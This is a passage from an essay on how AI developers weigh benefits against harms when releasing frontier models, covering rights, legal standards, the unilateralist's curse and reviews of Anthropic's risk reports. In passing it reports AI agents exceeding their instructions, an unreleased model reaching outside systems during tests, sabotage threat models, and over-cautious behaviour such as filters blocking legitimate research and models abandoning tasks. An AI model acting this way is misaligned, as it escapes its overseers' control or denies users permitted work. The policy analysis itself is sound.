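The biggest gap is in the benefits. Everything that people lose while they wait, from medical advice to help with paperwork, is counted in a single delay cost of 0.05 a week. Landolt and colleagues had no public data to estimate this figure, so they chose one from the range in which the best length for the head start is not obvious. If the figure were above 0.145, a 24-week head start would be worse than immediate release, though a shorter one might still be worthwhile. For the example release, a 24-week delay would forgo about $4.1 billion in net gains, so early access for defenders would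 have to prevent at least that much additional damage. The developer would also need to keep its lead for the whole 24 weeks. If a rival released an equally capable model without safeguards after three months, attackers would have that model, and the remaining 11 weeks of delay would mostly hurt the developer's own users.

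## Fixed limits, and who should do the weighing

A 24-week head start for defenders would pass a cost-benefit test if it prevented more than $4.1 billion of damage, regardless of who gained and who lost. Some critics reject this test because they think people have rights that other people's gains cannot outweigh, so a release has to stay within certain limits however large its benefits. Others accept weighing harms against benefits but object when the company that sells the model does it.

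### Risks that people never agreed to

In the example release, 1.9 billion people who never use the model each lose $10 and share the risk of disaster. These losses are small, but nobody asked these people whether they accept them. If a disaster threatens everyone alive equally, each person's chance of dying is 1 in 80 million, a loss of about 12 cents at $10 million per life.

Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk of harm. He grants that the right cannot be absolute, because then nobody could drive to work. He allows an exception when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person at risk. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but nearly all of them benefit from being able to use the roads.

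The example release fails this test as it stands, because non-users get nothing in return. For Hansson, it matters whether users actually pay non-users the compensation that is only hypothetical in the Kaldor-Hicks test, or whether non-users benefit in some other way, such as by having doctors who use the model.

A utilitarian will reply that withholding the model also leaves people with losses they never agreed to, such as the farmer whose crop fails. Defenders of rights usually answer that a developer who withholds a model does nothing to the farmer, while one who releases it gives a tool to people who will use it to rob a pensioner. This distinction is harder for a government to use, because a government owes protection to both the farmer and the pensioner.

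The case for treating rights as fixed limits seems strongest when the gains come from wronging someone. Suppose an image model lets 10 million people make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Each user would pay $20 to do this, and each of 10,000 victims suffers a harm valued at $10,000. The gains come to $200 million and the harm to $100 million, yet hardly anyone would call that a reason to release the model. Analysts can avoid this result by refusing to count the users' enjoyment, as they refuse to count a thief's, but then they have applied a fixed limit before adding anything up.

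Most people who believe in such rights also think that a large enough catastrophe can override them. If a developer may expose one person to a risk in order to save a million lives but not to save ten, exposing that person must become permissible at some number in between. Choosing that number requires weighing the right against the lives saved.

### Things without a price

In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argue that life, health and nature have no market price, and that substitutes such as the extra pay for dangerous jobs do not measure what people lose. Companies can usually say what a safety rule will cost them, but many of its benefits have no figure, so the total tends to weigh against protection. They want officials to consider costs and benefits together without reducing them to one number.

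With Rachel Massey, they tested their view on past decisions, including the removal of lead from petrol. They concluded that cost-benefit analysis would probably have opposed the early restrictions on lead, because nobody could yet put a value on much of the harm. Defenders of the method point out that when the US Environmental Protection Agency did analyse lead in 1985, it found benefits far larger than the costs and tightened the limit. Both can be right, because the method worked once researchers had measured the damage, but by then children had been breathing lead for decades. Researchers have not yet measured many of the diffuse harms of AI.

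A society that declines to price a life still trades lives for money. If one safety rule costs $50 million for each life it saves and another costs $1 million, moving $50 million from the first to the second would save 49 more people. A critic can answer that nobody will move the money, because a company spared an expensive safeguard keeps the savings.

Ziosi and colleagues prefer safety standards that define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, over general business standards that also treat opportunities as part of risk. Under their approach, a user's gain does not cancel a bystander's injury. They also say that a cost-benefit table for a frontier model is hard to fill in, because what the model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what others build on top, and because most organisations do not systematically list the ways people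 might misuse their systems. An analyst cannot put a value on an effect that nobody has listed, but fixed limits have the same problem, because a developer has to know about a danger to test for it.

### The price inside a limit

Anyone who sets a limit short of a complete ban makes a trade-off. Suppose an AI agent exceeds its instructions twice in every million tasks, and its developer sets a limit of one. To meet the limit, the developer trains the model to be more cautious, and the model now gives up on 1,000 more tasks per million, each worth $20 to a user. The developer has in effect decided that preventing one breach is worth at least $20,000.

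OpenAI faced a choice like this with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it withheld because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's Saachi Jain on the trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. In the quoted remarks, Jain doesn't say what rate of scope breaches OpenAI would have accepted or estimate what users would lose without the model.

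OpenAI's written rule is no more exact. Its *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy models above a "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" their risks. Someone has to decide when reducing those risks further is no longer worthwhile. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

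The case for a limit is that a developer can set it before having a finished product to sell. In established risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept before it estimates the risk. A cost-benefit analysis has more estimates that a developer eager to release could adjust. In the example release, four changes that would each be easy to defend increase the net gain from $9 billion to $19.1 billion: raising the number of users and the value to each by 10%, and lowering the number of people harmed and the cost to each by 10%.

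Developers can also change a limit that gets in their way. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). That revision was meant to tighten security, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that a leading developer would change or otherwise ignore a threshold if its model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. He also expects developers to hold back a model that looks dangerous even if it has crossed no threshold. He would allow them to loosen a rule on good evidence, but wants them to make real sacrifices first, especially when a release depends on the change.

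### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic says it weighs benefits against risks. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under its new policy, and a second followed in August. Both cover the company's models as a group and rate a few catastrophic dangers in words.

| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models sabotaging or harming on their own initiative | Very low but not negligible | Low |
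| AI that automates research | Very low | Low |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible for known types; low but very uncertain for new ones | Low but not negligible |

February's benefits section is about four pages long. Anthropic argues that staying among the leading developers lets it put extra effort into valuable uses such as biology, make safety practices cheap enough for rivals to copy, and inform governments and the public. It cites discounts of 70% to 75% for non-profits and more than 10,000 scientists who had used its research connectors in the previous four weeks. It does not estimate the value of any of this in money, lives or welfare. In two sentences, it concludes that it believes its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because the risks are low and the work keeps the company in a position to do these things.

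Ordinary users hardly appear in this account, because Anthropic deliberately counted only the benefits it adds beyond those of the industry as a whole. Most diffuse harms are missing too. An appendix leaves political bias, self-harm, users' delusions and effects on jobs to other research programmes, on the grounds that studying a few severe dangers closely leads to better safeguards than spreading effort over many. The same approach to the example release would count the $1 billion for the disaster but leave out both the $30 billion gain and the $20 billion loss.

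An analyst would also find it hard to reject any particular model using this test. The benefits it includes come from the company's position, so they support almost any release that helps Anthropic keep that position. To judge one release, the analyst would have to compare Anthropic's position with and without that model on the market. In February, the company would probably have remained a leading developer either way.

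Anthropic admits that its own progress may speed up other developers, who can copy its models, pick up its ideas and attract investors by pointing to its success. The company says it is unclear whether faster AI development is good or bad overall, and calls this a meaningful caveat to its finding of low risk. If the speedup is as large as the company's critics think, whether it is good or bad matters more than any of the listed benefits.

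In one passage, Anthropic comes closer to a real cost-benefit analysis by weighing the benefits of a specific safeguard against its drawbacks. It considered extending its strictest filters to cover new kinds of biological weapons, but worried about obstructing useful research in the life sciences. It was not sure that any way of getting the risk to very low levels would be worth the downsides for society.

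Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is much longer, with more than 65 pages on misaligned models alone. According to Mowshowitz, the benefits now include Anthropic restricting Mythos Preview, refusing some military and surveillance uses, supporting state safety laws and publishing information about its own failures. Anthropic again concludes that the benefits of its work outweigh the harms. Mowshowitz replies that the company obviously cannot be objective about this, though he sees merit on both sides.

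The August edition has three threat models, all catastrophic, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* cautions that they are not a complete list. In Mowshowitz's summary, labour market disruption comes up in the benefits section, where Anthropic takes credit for engaging with the problem. In its discussion of biological weapons, Anthropic treats a risk of 2% a decade as a high estimate, but Mowshowitz considers it too low even without AI.

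Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) has more figures for benefits. Claude helps the World Health Organization's Africa office produce its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day, and it has helped security teams find more than 33,000 serious software flaws. To weigh harms against these benefits, someone must first decide how much an hour saved or a flaw repaired is worth.

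The Risk Reports' disclosures have been more useful than their verdicts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August edition revealed that bioweapon filters had been missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months. A developer that announced only that its models had met a safety standard would have had less reason to mention the missing filters.

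### METR's reviews

METR found that the February section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had become too good for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job. With a sample that small, even if 16 randomly chosen employees all answered no, as many as 17% of the staff could plausibly think the answer was yes.

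METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including its own tests of the model, supported that conclusion. A reader who checked only whether METR agreed with the rating would have missed that the published argument for it was weak.

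For the August edition, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data about automated research. METR agreed that the risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was much lighter, drawing only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect better terms in future. A favourable review is weaker evidence than it looks while the developer holds such a veto, because the public might never see an unfavourable one.

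### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that five developers could each publish the weights of a similar model, and that publishing would do more harm than good. Each developer studies the question separately and has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would do more good than harm. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one publishes.

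Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, even if all of them mean well. The problem gets worse as the group grows, whereas majority decisions tend to get better.

| Number of developers | Chance of harmful publication if each decides alone | Chance if a majority decides |
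|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% |
| 9 | 87% | 2% |

Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that members of such a group should talk before acting and follow the group's decision even when they disagree with it. A member who can do neither should demand more evidence than she would if she were the only one able to act. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, because the winner is often whoever has overestimated the prize's value the most.

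To see how much more evidence is needed, suppose publication would do $8.4 billion of net harm, and each developer's estimate follows a bell curve around the true value with a standard deviation of $10 billion. Each developer then has a 20% chance of estimating a net benefit. To limit the chance that any of the five publishes to 20%, each should refuse unless it estimates a net benefit of at least $8.7 billion. The example release, at $9 billion, would barely qualify.

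These figures assume that the developers make independent mistakes. But developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they will often make the same mistakes, which brings the chance of a harmful publication closer to 20%. Signs of the curse still appeared with GPT-2, when a single researcher announced that he would publish his own copy against OpenAI's wishes.

Vetoes create the reverse problem. If five regulators must all approve a beneficial release, and each independently has a 20% chance of misjudging it as harmful, there is a 67% chance that at least one blocks it.

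### Sellers as judges

The five developers above make honest mistakes, but real developers also earn money from a release. If the prospect of profit raises each developer's chance of error from 20% to 30%, the chance that at least one publishes rises from 67% to 83%.

Anthropic has a strong financial interest in its own verdicts. By autumn 2026, it had filed to sell shares to the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers that the company has repeatedly made choices that lost it business. He says Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February but did not make them generally available until June, in a reply to a critic that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He thinks Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting. He adds that the company's biology filters block so many legitimate questions that competitors advertise their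 own models as more permissive.

These examples are good evidence that Anthropic does not simply release whatever will sell, but weaker evidence that it can judge its own social value. People who have given up a lot for a project often overrate it, and the February verdict depends on the claim that Anthropic staying at the frontier is good for the world.

### Legal standards

American courts have long compared the cost of a precaution with the risk it would have reduced. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner had been careless. Under what lawyers now call the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

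*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss it would cause. When a precaution only reduces the risk, the right-hand side is the reduction in expected loss.

A release can be negligent under the formula even if it does more good than harm. The safeguard considered earlier would cost users $6 billion and save everyone $10 billion in fraud and checking, so leaving it out would be negligent by Hand's reasoning. Yet the release would have a net gain of $9 billion without the safeguard, compared with $13 billion with it.

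Lawsuits are a poor way to enforce this when harm is spread across many people. Someone who has lost $10 will not sue alone, and a court may blame the fraudster instead of the developer. Lawsuits also work poorly for very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer is worth $1 trillion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million. It would have too little financial reason to prevent the disaster even if courts worked perfectly.

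Jurors may also object to a written cost-benefit analysis. In experiments that the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had weighed lives against the cost of a safety improvement before rejecting the improvement. A developer's lawyers therefore have some reason to prefer a statement that a model met a fixed standard, even if someone inside the company weighed the harms and benefits.

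The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, relies on limits. Signatories set criteria in advance for how much systemic risk they will accept, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. They do not have to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Each developer writes its own criteria, so two companies could reach different decisions about the same model and both comply.

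New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the RAISE Act. The bill prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A court might have had to weigh risk against benefit to apply this apparently fixed limit, because in negligence law a risk is usually unreasonable when it is too great for the benefit it brings. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version drops the prohibition and leaves the release decision to developers. It requires them to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

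None of these rules for AI deals well with the $20 billion that people lose in the example. The original RAISE Act covered harm from weapons of mass destruction or from crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human involvement, so it left out ordinary fraudsters who use a chatbot. California's law on frontier AI counts damage above $1 billion only if it comes from a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks in one process, so a company can meet both sets of rules without estimating the total of the small losses a model causes the public.

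### Licensing and outside review

Under a licensing system, a developer would need a government's permission before releasing a frontier model. This would deal with both the seller's conflict of interest and the unilateralist's curse, at least within one country. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects that licensing would give officials power over a technology that people use to think, speak and run businesses. They could use that power to punish a company they dislike or protect one they favour. He has proposed instead that private bodies certify developers that choose to take part, in return for some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The government would authorise and supervise these bodies.

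Ball's worry is reasonable even if officials act in good faith. If Anthropic's account is right, the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days prevented very little harm. However, protection from lawsuits would remove much of a developer's remaining financial reason to prevent misuse, so certification would need to be rigorous.

Some developers now accept that a government should be able to block the release of a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government stop developers from releasing models that pose a serious danger of catastrophe, with safeguards against abuse of that power. A related Anthropic framework mentions licensing model evaluators as one task for a federal law. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and California bills on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors.

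An outside reviewer whose judgment is no better than the developer's can still help. Suppose the five developers all need approval from the same reviewer, who, like each of them, has a 20% chance of misjudging a harmful release. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of theirs, the chance of a harmful release falls from 67% to about 13%. The review would also block some good releases. If a developer and a reviewer each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial model, and both must approve it, the chance that it is withheld rises from 20% to 36%.

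The gain depends on the reviewer having private information and being free to publish an unwelcome answer, and on what the developer has written down. METR could criticize the survey of 16 employees because Anthropic had described it and drawn a conclusion from it. The February Risk Report doesn't estimate how much the company's models harm the public through fraud and time spent checking messages, so METR had no such estimate to test.
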